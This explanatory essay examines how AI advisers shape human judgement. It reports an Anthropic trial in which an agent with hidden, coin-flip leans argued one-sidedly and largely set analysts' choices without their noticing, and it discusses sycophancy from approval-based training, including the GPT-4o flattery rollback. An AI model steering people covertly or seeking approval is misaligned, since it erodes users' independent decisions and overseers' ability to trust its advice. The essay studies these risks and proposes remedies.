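| Farms covered | Those enrolled in the service | The whole membership |
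| Weighting | Every farm equally | By production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

Each analytical choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough for it to cross the board's threshold, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial.

For every analyst and every decision, a coin flip determined the agent's lean, the option it would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts did not know about the leans.

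On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the option the agent leaned towards 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. They chose against it 14 percent of the time, so the agent's influence was 86 − 14 = 72 percentage points. If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, the coin flip that set the agent's lean determined about 72 of every 100 choices. In the other 28, the analyst would have chosen the same option however the coin landed.

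Herdağdelen and colleagues had registered four effects of the lean for testing:

| Outcome | Effect of the lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The four analytical choices | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Switching away from a side already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |

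The effect on the final recommendation is uncertain. If the lean made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large about 7 percent of the time, which misses the usual 5 percent standard. But the agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, through the four earlier choices. In an unplanned analysis, the leans on those choices alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82 percent is a rough figure because there were at most 50 recommendations to predict. The mechanism is plausible, though, because an analyst who accepts the agent's measure, method, farms and weights gets an estimate that points to a recommendation.

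Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed with them. Together with the 53-point effect, this implies that they switched only about 7 percent of the time when it agreed.

Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Nobody suspected that the agent's positions had been assigned, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study.

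The AI agent had stated its preference before the analyst took a position in 77 percent of decisions, and in 39 percent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026) reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and distrust of AI did not reliably help. This fits older research on experts, including an experiment described in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026), in which estate agents and students both anchored on a manipulated asking price. The students admitted this, while most of the estate agents insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

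### Whether the analysts did anything wrong

Both options were defensible, so the 86 percent rate at which analysts followed the agent is not an error rate. A busy analyst who knows little about farming might sensibly accept a sound argument about how to weight farms and spend the hour on something else. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along.

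According to 新智元, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind called the result classic subconscious manipulation. The agent told no lies, however. Its influence came from "making the case for only one option", in the researchers' words, and it rarely explained why a competent expert might choose the other. The stronger criticism is that the analysts' accounts were misleading. A board reading them would have thought it was getting an independent expert's view of how to measure productivity, but a coin toss had mostly determined the choice.

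Analysts who used the agent also did better on the parts of the work that do have right answers. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 6 percent of the analyses done with the agent and 55 percent of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. But only 11 people worked without the agent, apparently by choice, so this comparison is much weaker than the randomised one.

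The trial has other limits. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 of the 50 participants had started. An effect of 72 points hardly depends on the details of a plan, but the late registration is another reason to be cautious about the 17-point result. The trial used one task, with synthetic data, and the participants knew the statistics but not the subject. Nearly a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. A heart specialist who has chosen between stents and medicine for 20 years may be harder to influence.

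The researchers also told the agent to take sides. Ordinary agents don't have that instruction, but they still have preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If ten cooperatives used it and reached the same conclusion, their agreement would look like ten independent opinions but might reflect one default. A confident colleague who speaks first in a meeting also sways the others, and because the trial had no comparison with human advisers, it doesn't show whether an AI does so more.

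### Four remedies and the evidence for them

Nobody has yet tested these remedies directly against an agent with a known lean, so the evidence for each is indirect.

**Writing down criteria beforehand.** Before it consults the program, the hospital could record that it considers one missed heart attack as bad as ten needless admissions. A criterion like this helps more than a preference for one option because people can test the program's arguments against it. In the trial, analysts who already had a preference abandoned it in most disagreements, which suggests that a preference alone is weak protection. Committing to an answer first didn't protect physicians from a malfunctioning program either.

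*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a study of how two coding agents analyse social science data, provides some evidence about criteria. In one test, the researchers told the agents to pick, among defensible approaches, the result closest to a hypothesis. One agent's verdict on the hypothesis flipped. It had planned less explicitly from the start, rather than relaxing a criterion it had stated. A person can prevent this, or at least make any departure visible, by fixing the criteria before the agent starts.

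**Asking for the best case on both sides.** Herdağdelen and colleagues recommend this remedy, which directly addresses the one-sided argument. They also suggest that agents could ask for the person's view before giving their own. Turner proposes putting the request into the agent's standing instructions, so that it always points out judgement calls and explains why a competent analyst might decide differently. This is easy to do, but an AI can argue both sides and still make one sound better. The hospital can check for this by repeating the coin-flip test. The remedy works if having to argue for both stents and medicine reduces the program's influence on the choice from 50 points to 10.

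**Running the analysis under every defensible choice.** The four two-way choices in the farming study make 16 possible analyses, which an agent can run in little more time than one. Suppose the hospital can't agree whether a missed heart attack is as bad as 3 needless admissions or 10. It also can't agree whether to count heart attacks within 30 days or within a year. The longer period adds 30 patients who arguably needed admission, of whom the cautious policy had admitted 25 and the current policy 5. The costs, counted in needless admissions, are:

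| Weight of a missed heart attack | Within 30 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Current 180, cautious 220 | Current 250, cautious 210 |
| 10 | Current 390, cautious 290 | Current 635, cautious 315 |

The cautious policy costs less in three of the four analyses. The hospital's staff need to argue only about whether anyone would defend the fourth, which combines a low weight with a short period. If the same policy had cost less in all four, it would not have mattered who chose the weight and period or what influenced them.

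In the coding-agent study, the instruction to favour the hypothesis barely changed the estimates across 20 runs for each agent and condition, even for the agent whose verdict reversed. The hospital should therefore look at the whole table and decide in advance how it will draw a conclusion from the numbers. Somebody must also draw up the list of defensible choices, because the program can leave one out if it does this itself.

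**Disclosing the AI's lean.** The program could display a notice that it tends to favour stents. The evidence that such a notice helps its reader is poor. Requarth describes a March 2026 study in *Science Advances* in which people wrote essays on contentious issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes shifted towards the suggestions, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented the shift. In a 1997 experiment by Fogg and Nass, people rated their own performance higher after praise from a computer, even though the researchers had told them the praise was unrelated to how they had done.

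Disclosure may be more useful to others. A board that knows the agent favours yield per hectare can ask to see the estimate per operating cost. The board shouldn't rely on the analyst to say how much the agent contributed, because few participants in the trial mentioned it.

Running every defensible analysis looks like the best of the four approaches when calculation is possible, because it doesn't require anyone to notice an influence that experts usually miss. When a choice depends on one patient's wishes, there is nothing to recalculate, so hearing both sides is more useful.

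### Which calls people should keep

Suppose the 67-year-old woman with chest pain turns out to have a narrowed artery. She might put up with some pain to avoid a procedure, or she might want to climb stairs comfortably again as soon as possible. The evidence doesn't settle the choice, so it depends on someone's values. Because she will live with the result, the argument from autonomy supports her claim to decide much more strongly than the doctor's. If the program's preference sways the doctor, and the doctor's advice sways her, her treatment may depend on a preference that is neither hers nor the doctor's.

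The coin flips suggest that most of the analysts would have found the opposite argument just as convincing, so their agreement can't have depended much on what they already valued. This weakens the objection that people take advice all the time, and that someone who finds an argument convincing has still decided freely. The objection is stronger when people have no relevant values. Few analysts hold deep convictions about weighting farms by production, so they lose little when an agent settles the question for them.

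A second argument concerns the people affected. A farmer who loses the advisory service may ask why the cooperative measured yield per hectare. The analyst can give a sound reason, but would probably have given an equally sound one for the other measure if the coin had landed differently. Some would say that only the quality of the reason matters, which may satisfy a farmer who just wants to know that the decision was defensible, but not one who was promised that an independent person had weighed the farmers' interests. KIberblick reports the researchers' conclusion that a signature under a recommendation is becoming weaker evidence of independent judgement, and that organisations should choose which decisions need such judgement and allow time for it.

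The argument from moral skill is that people learn to weigh one person's harm against another's by doing it and taking responsibility for the result. A doctor who always accepts the program's balance between missed heart attacks and needless admissions may stop noticing the trade-off, and would then be a poor judge of whether the program gets it right. Whether people do lose this skill is an empirical question. Even if they do, that is only a reason to keep making enough of these decisions to stay in practice, not a reason to keep any particular ones. Patients also shouldn't be put at risk so that a doctor can practise if old cases would work as well.

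The argument against all of this is that worse decisions harm third parties. If an AI would prevent more deaths than a doctor, the doctor's wish to exercise judgement is a bad reason to let patients die. This argument is very strong for work with a right answer, such as writing correct code or detecting a blood clot. It is weaker for judgement calls, because there is no agreed standard for which decision is worse when both options are defensible.

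Human judgement calls can be arbitrary too. Requarth mentions German legal professionals whose sentences varied with a roll of loaded dice. Two patients with the same narrowed artery may get different treatments because they saw different doctors. A program that consistently favoured one treatment would at least treat them alike, but if that tendency were a bad one, it would affect every patient.

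The arguments favour keeping people in charge of calls that change the outcome and depend on the values of those who must live with it. Examples are how much weight to give a missed heart attack and whether to choose a stent or medicine. People can hand over calls where every defensible option leads to about the same result. The AI can do most of the calculation for both kinds of call. The hospital should also be more reluctant to hand over decisions that are hard to reverse.

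In research, people still make many of these calls themselves. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well AI agents judge which experiments are worth running, cites an assessment by the evaluation group METR, which saw no sign that any of four leading AI companies left its research priorities or budget to agents. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), based on interviews with 17 scientists, starts from the premise that scientists who delegate work to an AI remain responsible for how it is done. But a scientist who sets the agenda and then accepts an agent's advice on measures and methods may be making less of the decision than it seems.

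### Partner or tool

How much judgement people should hand over depends partly on whether they see an AI as a partner or a tool. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) defends a version of the tool view. Pennock argues that agents that carry out research independently can't be authors, because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute, and also rejects calling them scientists. In Pennock's view, the people who use them must oversee them, disclose what they did and answer questions about the work.

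People who prefer the word "partner" can accept all of that. A blind person and a guide dog work as partners, though nobody holds the dog morally responsible. In this weak sense, a partner only has to work towards a common goal and adapt to the other's actions, which an AI agent can do. In a stronger sense, partners choose their goals together, make promises and have something to lose by breaking them. Current AI systems fit this description much less easily, and people disagree about whether any AI could fit it.

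Calling an AI a "partner" or a "tool" can mislead people. "Partner" may encourage them to trust it as they would a colleague who shares the blame. "Tool" suggests something with no preferences, like a calculator, which gives people no reason to ask which option it favours. Yet the agent in the trial moved its users' choices by 72 points. When setting up a shared decision, it is safer to expect the AI to favour some options, as a colleague might, while leaving responsibility with people, as with any tool.

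### The public dispute of November 2026

The same questions became a public argument between AI companies when Axios reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees think people should eventually hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). The article described a debate over whether humans should step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI opposed this, warning against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

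Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), in Newsweek, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that no gain in efficiency or security justifies giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reports that he also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with Amodei, as Constantin reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). The Straits Times noted that Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks on the topic.

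Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it do particular tasks. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) gives his examples of such tasks, including driving a car and designing a cancer drug. He called more agency for AI "clearly desirable in many cases" of this kind and said it would save many lives, which is the argument from harm to third parties. He also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, partly to limit its ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

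None of the executives quoted defended handing government to AI, so the practical disagreement is about which tasks amount to governing. Anthropic's own trial makes Amodei's distinction harder to apply. The agent's only task was to help analyse some farm data, but its preferences on four technical choices largely predicted what the analysts would recommend to the board. A government that kept every final vote for people but had one AI do its analysis could be in the same position as the cooperative.

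An AI company could also give its models a rule that ranks human control above finishing the task. Under this rule, a model would have to accept shutdown and abandon any task it could finish only by working around its limits.

Such a ranking helps when a person wants one thing and the AI is doing another. If a doctor tells an agent to stop before it changes a patient's medicines, the agent should stop, even if the discharge plan stays unfinished. In the trial, the agent never resisted an order from the analysts. It would have used the other measure of productivity if they had asked, but most of them didn't know there was a choice of measures.

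## Arranging for both sides to learn

The analysts in Anthropic's trial worked with the agent for about an hour. A doctor who uses the same program for years has time to find out where it goes wrong and which options it favours, and the program can collect evidence about the doctor. Co-learning of this kind includes three processes, and each can fail while the others succeed:

- The doctor learns the task, for example by getting better at recognising a blood clot in the lung.
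- The doctor learns when the program is reliable, for example that it does well with routine patients and badly with those who have just had surgery.
- The program learns about the doctor's skills, preferences and reasons for overriding it.

A doctor who becomes very good at knowing when to trust the program may stop getting better at medicine, so a hospital has to check progress in each skill separately.

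Researchers have seldom observed both sides changing. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, classified 69 of 82 papers as describing adaptation in both directions. But they had searched for such papers, and the label describes how a system should work, not a measured change. Of the 77 papers they tabulated, 23 reported no participants and 15 had fewer than ten. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and found mutual adaptation in only 7. Only 11 of the 50 followed people beyond a single episode.

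Learning about a partner doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) cites a simulated search-and-rescue experiment in which structured co-learning helped people understand their AI partner but didn't necessarily improve the team's performance. The paper's own model can't show whether co-learning improves decisions, because it is a simulation whose equations assume that people and AI learn from each other's feedback.

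### What people learn from outcomes

Outcome feedback means telling decision-makers afterwards what the right answer was. Without it, a doctor who disagrees with an AI program never finds out which of them was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 10 of the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' summary gave participants outcome feedback. The typical study had one session of 30 cases and no practice.

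They then compared the pairs with the better of the two parties alone, again using Hedges' g.

| Conditions | Results | g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback was associated with an improvement of 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94) when the AI explained its answers, but made no clear difference when it didn't. One plausible reason is that people can use outcomes to test the explanations. For example, the program might often cite normal heart tests as its reason for sending patients home. If several of those patients come back with clots, the doctor learns that this reason is weak. A doctor who never hears about the clots may find it persuasive.

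This comparison is correlational because no study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The effect kept the same direction when Berger and colleagues accounted for each of the other study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered. But the most encouraging estimate is based on 24 results, and its interval includes zero. The true benefit could also be larger, because most studies reported only average performance, which combines people's early attempts with their later ones.

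The smaller the difference between the doctor's and the program's accuracy, the more patients a doctor must see to learn it. Suppose that among the 100 patients who have had surgery or taken a long flight, only the doctor is right about 35 and only the program is right about 10. A doctor who kept count would need about 25 such disagreements to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this lead, which means seeing roughly 550 patients of all kinds. Among all 400 non-routine patients, only the doctor is right about 80 and only the program is right about 70. Detecting that lead would take about 1,800 disagreements, or nearly 12,000 patients of all kinds. Most doctors will never learn such small differences from experience, but a hospital can find them by pooling its records.

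Emergency departments are also poor places to learn from outcomes. A patient the doctor sends home may have a heart attack and go to another hospital, while treatment may prevent a heart attack in a patient the doctor admits, making the admission look unnecessary. Berger and colleagues warn that late or noisy feedback obstructs learning.

Reviewing only some decisions can teach the wrong lesson. The selective doctor made 30 wrong decisions by refusing good advice and 40 by accepting harmful advice. If the hospital reviews only the overrides that went badly, the doctor will hear about the 30 errors but not the 40, and will probably override less often. The hospital should report outcomes for every kind of disagreement, including cases where the doctor gave way. It should also include some cases where the doctor and the AI agreed, since otherwise nobody will discover the 50 errors they shared.

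### How the AI learns about the doctor

The simplest thing for the program to learn is how often the doctor is right about each type of patient. It can start with the average for the doctor's colleagues and adjust it as results arrive. If colleagues are right about 80 percent of surgical patients, the program might start as if the new doctor had already judged 20 such patients and got 16 right. If the doctor then gets 9 of the next 10 right, the estimate becomes 25 out of 30, or 83 percent. Giving older cases less weight lets the estimate follow a doctor who is improving or falling out of practice. Few systems attempt anything similar. Moghaddam and Alipour found that only 10 of the 50 works they examined modelled uncertainty about the person at all, mostly through coarse traits, questionnaires or how far people relied on the AI.

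Overrides contain more information but are harder to interpret. When the doctor admits a patient whom the program would have sent home, the doctor may have noticed a swollen calf, may give more weight to missed heart attacks than the program does, or may be wrong. The program should include calf swelling in its inputs in the first case, change how it weighs missed heart attacks against unnecessary admissions in the second, and change nothing in the third. Recording a short reason with each override helps to distinguish the first two cases, and the outcomes of many similar overrides help to identify the third.

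An assistance game is a mathematical model of an AI that tries to help a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a version in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person and the AI receive the same score, but only the person knows what earns points. The AI starts with several possibilities for what earns points and treats the person's actions as evidence about which is correct.

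Suppose the program knows that the doctor considers a missed heart attack as bad as either 3 or 10 needless admissions, and at first thinks the two equally likely. A patient has a 15 percent risk. Measured in needless admissions, the expected costs are:

| Doctor's weight | Sending her home | Admitting her |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.15 × 10 = 1.50 | 0.85 |

A doctor with a weight of 3 would send the patient home, and one with a weight of 10 would admit her. If doctors act on their own weights nine times out of ten, seeing this doctor admit her should raise the program's probability for a weight of 10 from 50 to 90 percent.

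The program can also calculate whether to ask about the weight before it recommends anything. If it doesn't ask, it should recommend admission, because its expected harm is equivalent to 0.85 needless admissions, compared with 0.975 for sending her home. If it asks first, it can choose the better option for either answer, which lowers the expected harm to (0.45 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.65. Asking therefore reduces the expected harm by the equivalent of 0.2 needless admissions. For a patient with a 2 percent risk, both weights favour sending her home, so there is no point in asking.

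This calculation gives an AI a reason to consult people only when their preferences matter. Its weakness is that it assumes the AI and the person have the same information about the patient. If the doctor admitted the woman because of her swollen calf, which the program didn't know about, the program would draw a false conclusion about the doctor's values and apply it to other patients.

### A naming game between people and a computer

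Two-way learning has most to offer when each side can observe something that the other can't. *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2025) describes an online game that created this situation. A person and a computer agent had to sort ten pictures of notched circles into at most three categories. The person saw each circle's brightness, size and notch angle, while the agent received data on brightness and colour. Neither had enough information to sort the circles correctly alone, and nobody told them the right answers.

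The two took turns proposing a name (A, B or C) for a circle, and the partner accepted or rejected it. Each pair did this 200 times. One version of the agent used an acceptance rule from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a probability distribution:

Probability of accepting = P(listener's category given the proposed name) / P(listener's category given the current name)

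If the result is greater than 1, the listener always accepts. Suppose the agent has put a circle in a category of reddish ones and currently calls it B. In its experience, 60 percent of the circles named B are reddish, compared with 30 percent of those named A. If the person proposes A, the agent accepts with a probability of 30/60, or 50 percent. The agent sometimes accepts a name that fits its own data less well, because the person may have seen something the agent cannot. In theory, if both players follow the rule, the names they settle on will come to reflect both players' observations, although neither sees the other's.

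Okumura and colleagues compared this agent with one that accepted every proposal and one that rejected every proposal. They scored the final names from 0 to 1 by how closely the names matched those from a statistical model that had both players' observations.

| Agent | People | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the acceptance rule | 26 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Always accepts | 20 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
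| Always rejects | 23 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The agent that followed the rule clearly did better than the one that always rejected, but not significantly better than the one that always accepted. People behaved roughly as the rule predicts, without knowing it. They accepted about 20 percent of the names the rule would always reject and about 85 percent of those it would always accept.

The experiment is good evidence that an AI can gain from a person's partial knowledge, but weaker evidence that people gain from the AI's. None of the differences between the people in the three groups was significant. The researchers also excluded 21 of their 90 recruits for inactivity or not following instructions, such as never changing a classification, which may have removed some of the people who adapted least. An agent that ignores its partner completely is also a weak baseline. The result was inconclusive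 on whether judging each of a doctor's proposals on the evidence works better than always accepting them, which a hospital would want to know.

### When a better version makes the pair worse

What a doctor has learned about a program applies to a particular version. The chest-pain program is right about 850 patients, and a new version is right about 880. The new version corrects 80 of the old errors but makes 50 new ones. One measure of the compatibility of an update is the share of the old version's successes that the new version keeps:

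Compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right = 800 / 850 = 94%

The effect on the pair depends on which patients are in the other 6 percent. Suppose the doctor has learned to accept the program's answer for the 600 routine patients and to ignore it for the other 400, judging 290 of them correctly.

| | Routine (600) | Others (400) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
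| Old version right | 570 | 280 | 850 |
| Successes lost | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Errors corrected | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| New version right | 535 | 345 | 880 |
| Pair with the old version | 570 | 290 | 860 |
| Pair with the new version | 535 | 290 | 825 |

The program now gets 30 more patients right, but the doctor and program together get 35 fewer right. All the new errors involve patients for whom the doctor had good reason to stop checking, and most of the improvement is on patients for whom the doctor ignores the program.

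Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, described this problem and found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates in any of three high-stakes fields. Their remedy is to retrain the model with an extra penalty for new errors:

Total loss = ordinary loss + w × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger w preserves more of the old successes but usually lowers overall accuracy. For the hospital, this might produce a version that is right about only 865 patients but loses just 5 of the old successes, a compatibility of 99 percent. If it still gets 570 routine patients right, the pair still gets 860 right.

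Whether that is the better choice depends on how fast the doctor adapts. A doctor who learned to follow the 880 version for every patient would reach 880 correct decisions, 20 more than the pair makes with the compatible version. But if learning this took 1,000 patients, the pair would make 35 fewer correct decisions in the meantime and would need another 1,750 patients to make up the loss. A hospital that can tell its doctors exactly which patients the new version handles differently should need less of this protection. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits the penalty to each user, since doctors with different patients rely on the AI being right in different cases. The results varied widely, and several of the variants it tested made the trade-off worse for some users.

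Continuous updates make the doctor's task harder still. Suppose a program overstates every risk by ten percentage points, and the doctor has learned to subtract ten. If an update removes the fault without notice, the doctor will keep subtracting ten and judge a patient with a true risk of 15 percent to have a risk of 5 percent. The doctor's correction is now dangerous, even though the program has become more accurate. This is a reason to let the program collect evidence all the time but change its behaviour only on announced dates.

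### When the AI learns from its own influence

The cheapest training data a hospital has are its past decisions. Once doctors use the program, however, many of those decisions contain its advice. The selective and the deferential doctor from the earlier test would leave these records:

| Out of 1,000 patients | Selective doctor | Deferential doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Program actually right | 850 | 850 |
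| Final decision matches the program | 910 | 975 |
| Program's errors recorded as correct | 90 | 140 |
| Program's correct answers recorded as errors | 30 | 15 |

If the hospital judged the program by how often it matched the final decision, it would report an accuracy of 91 percent with the selective doctor and 97.5 percent with the deferential one. The program would look better with the deferential doctor because that doctor overrides it less often. Training a new version on these records would also preserve most of the program's mistakes. A new version that perfectly imitated the deferential doctor's decisions would be right about 845 patients, fewer than the old version.

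Feedback loops can also make a small bias larger. Suppose doctors admit 55 of every 100 borderline patients who look the same in the records. A program built to match as many past decisions as possible will recommend admission for all 100. If some doctors follow this advice and the number admitted rises to 75, the next version will have stronger evidence for the same recommendation, even though no one has learned anything new about the patients.

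The psychologists Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot showed in experiments published in 2024 that such loops can change people as well as programs. In one task, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, and leaned slightly towards sad. An AI trained on their answers was more biased than they were, and people who then worked with this AI became more biased themselves. In a hospital, the bias a program had caused might therefore persist for a time after the program was removed.

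An AI can also learn to please the person it advises. If developers reward the program whenever the doctor accepts its advice, its best strategy is to predict what the doctor already thinks. If it predicted this perfectly, the doctor would accept its advice for every patient, but it would be right about only 800, the same number as the doctor alone. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. An assistance game doesn't automatically prevent this, because an AI that takes approval as proof of what someone wants will seek approval.

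Unless the hospital records what the doctor thought before seeing the program's advice, it can't detect whether the program is learning to please the doctor. Training on outcomes avoids much of this problem, but outcome data arrives late and is incomplete, so most hospitals will probably train on some human decisions too. They should prefer decisions doctors made before seeing the program's answer.

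### Do doctors lose skill?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and turned it on or off depending on the date. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

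Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, on the days without AI, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. But the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

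Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies also rose at the same time, from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspects that the two groups of patients still differed after the adjustments. She also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

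Another of the study's figures is hard to explain by loss of skill alone. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the 28.4 percent from before they had any AI. That difference could be due to chance. But if the AI was useful and the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, they should have found adenomas in a larger share of patients with the AI than before it was introduced. Either this AI helped very little or something else had changed, such as the patients or the workload.

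A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when the AI is taken away. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases and measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
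|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, the trial found no significant loss or gain of skill in either group compared with the start. For the experienced doctors, though, the confidence interval allows for a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. They may have largely ignored it, in which case they were unlikely to lose much skill from having it.

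Both results can be right. The Polish doctors worked without the AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less vigilant rather than less skilled. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classes the Polish finding as a signal that needs further testing, which seems fair.

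AI may even help people learn the task. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

Some loss of skill may be acceptable. When a tool does a task reliably, doctors may practise it less and spend their attention elsewhere. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published reply to the Polish study. They consider it unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities that people need when the tool is missing or wrong.

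The chest-pain example suggests that the second of these dangers is the larger. Suppose the selective doctor handles disagreements as well as before, but the doctor's unaided score falls from 800 to 760, and 15 of the 40 lost successes involve patients whom the program gets wrong. The doctor then corrects 51 of the program's errors instead of 60, and the pair's score falls from 880 to 866. If the program is also out of service for 2 percent of patients, the lost skill reduces correct decisions during those outages by less than one per 1,000 patients. The main reason to protect doctors' skill is therefore that they need it every day to notice when a working program is wrong, and keeping them ready for a breakdown is a minor reason.

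### Practice, delayed advice and unassisted cases

van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in simulation. They also want hospitals to audit doctors' performance with and without the AI as separate figures. Nobody has yet shown that such practice prevents a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to this and other letters, described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to establish whether the loss is real.

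The selective doctor is right about 88 percent of patients with the program and 80 percent without it, so practising without it on real patients means about eight more wrong decisions per 100 patients. Practising on old cases with known outcomes avoids this harm and gives immediate feedback, which real patients seldom provide. It is less suitable for skills that depend on examining a patient in person.

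Delaying the advice until the doctor has recorded an answer disadvantages patients less. The delay did not protect physicians from a malfunctioning AI in the heart-sound experiment, but it lets the doctor practise on every patient and gives the program training data that its advice on that patient has not influenced.

These first answers may still be worse than the doctor's best, because the doctor knows the program's advice will follow. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on mammograms in which physicians detected less when they expected AI support. So the hospital also needs some cases in which the doctor knows no advice will follow. In a small random sample, one doctor could judge the patient without the program while a colleague who can see its answer makes the actual decision. This doesn't disadvantage the patient, but it takes a second doctor's time.

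With a small reserve of cases, a hospital can detect only large changes in a doctor's score. With 50 cases, the margin of error around a score of 80 percent is 11 points either way. Detecting a fall from 80 to 76 percent would take nearly 1,700 cases before the change and the same number after it, while detecting a fall to 65 percent would take about 140 in each period. Few doctors see enough patients to detect the smaller fall, so a hospital would have to pool results across a department or have its doctors repeat a fixed set of difficult old cases.

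The hospital can also use the reserved cases to test the program, provided the developers never train on them. If the program's accuracy is rising on the ordinary records but not on the reserved cases, it has probably been learning from its own influence. The hospital could use the same cases to fill the gap that Berger and colleagues found in the research. It could give a random half of its doctors monthly outcomes with the program's explanations, give the other half only the explanations, and see after a year which group had become better at judging when the program is wrong.

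## Building the system

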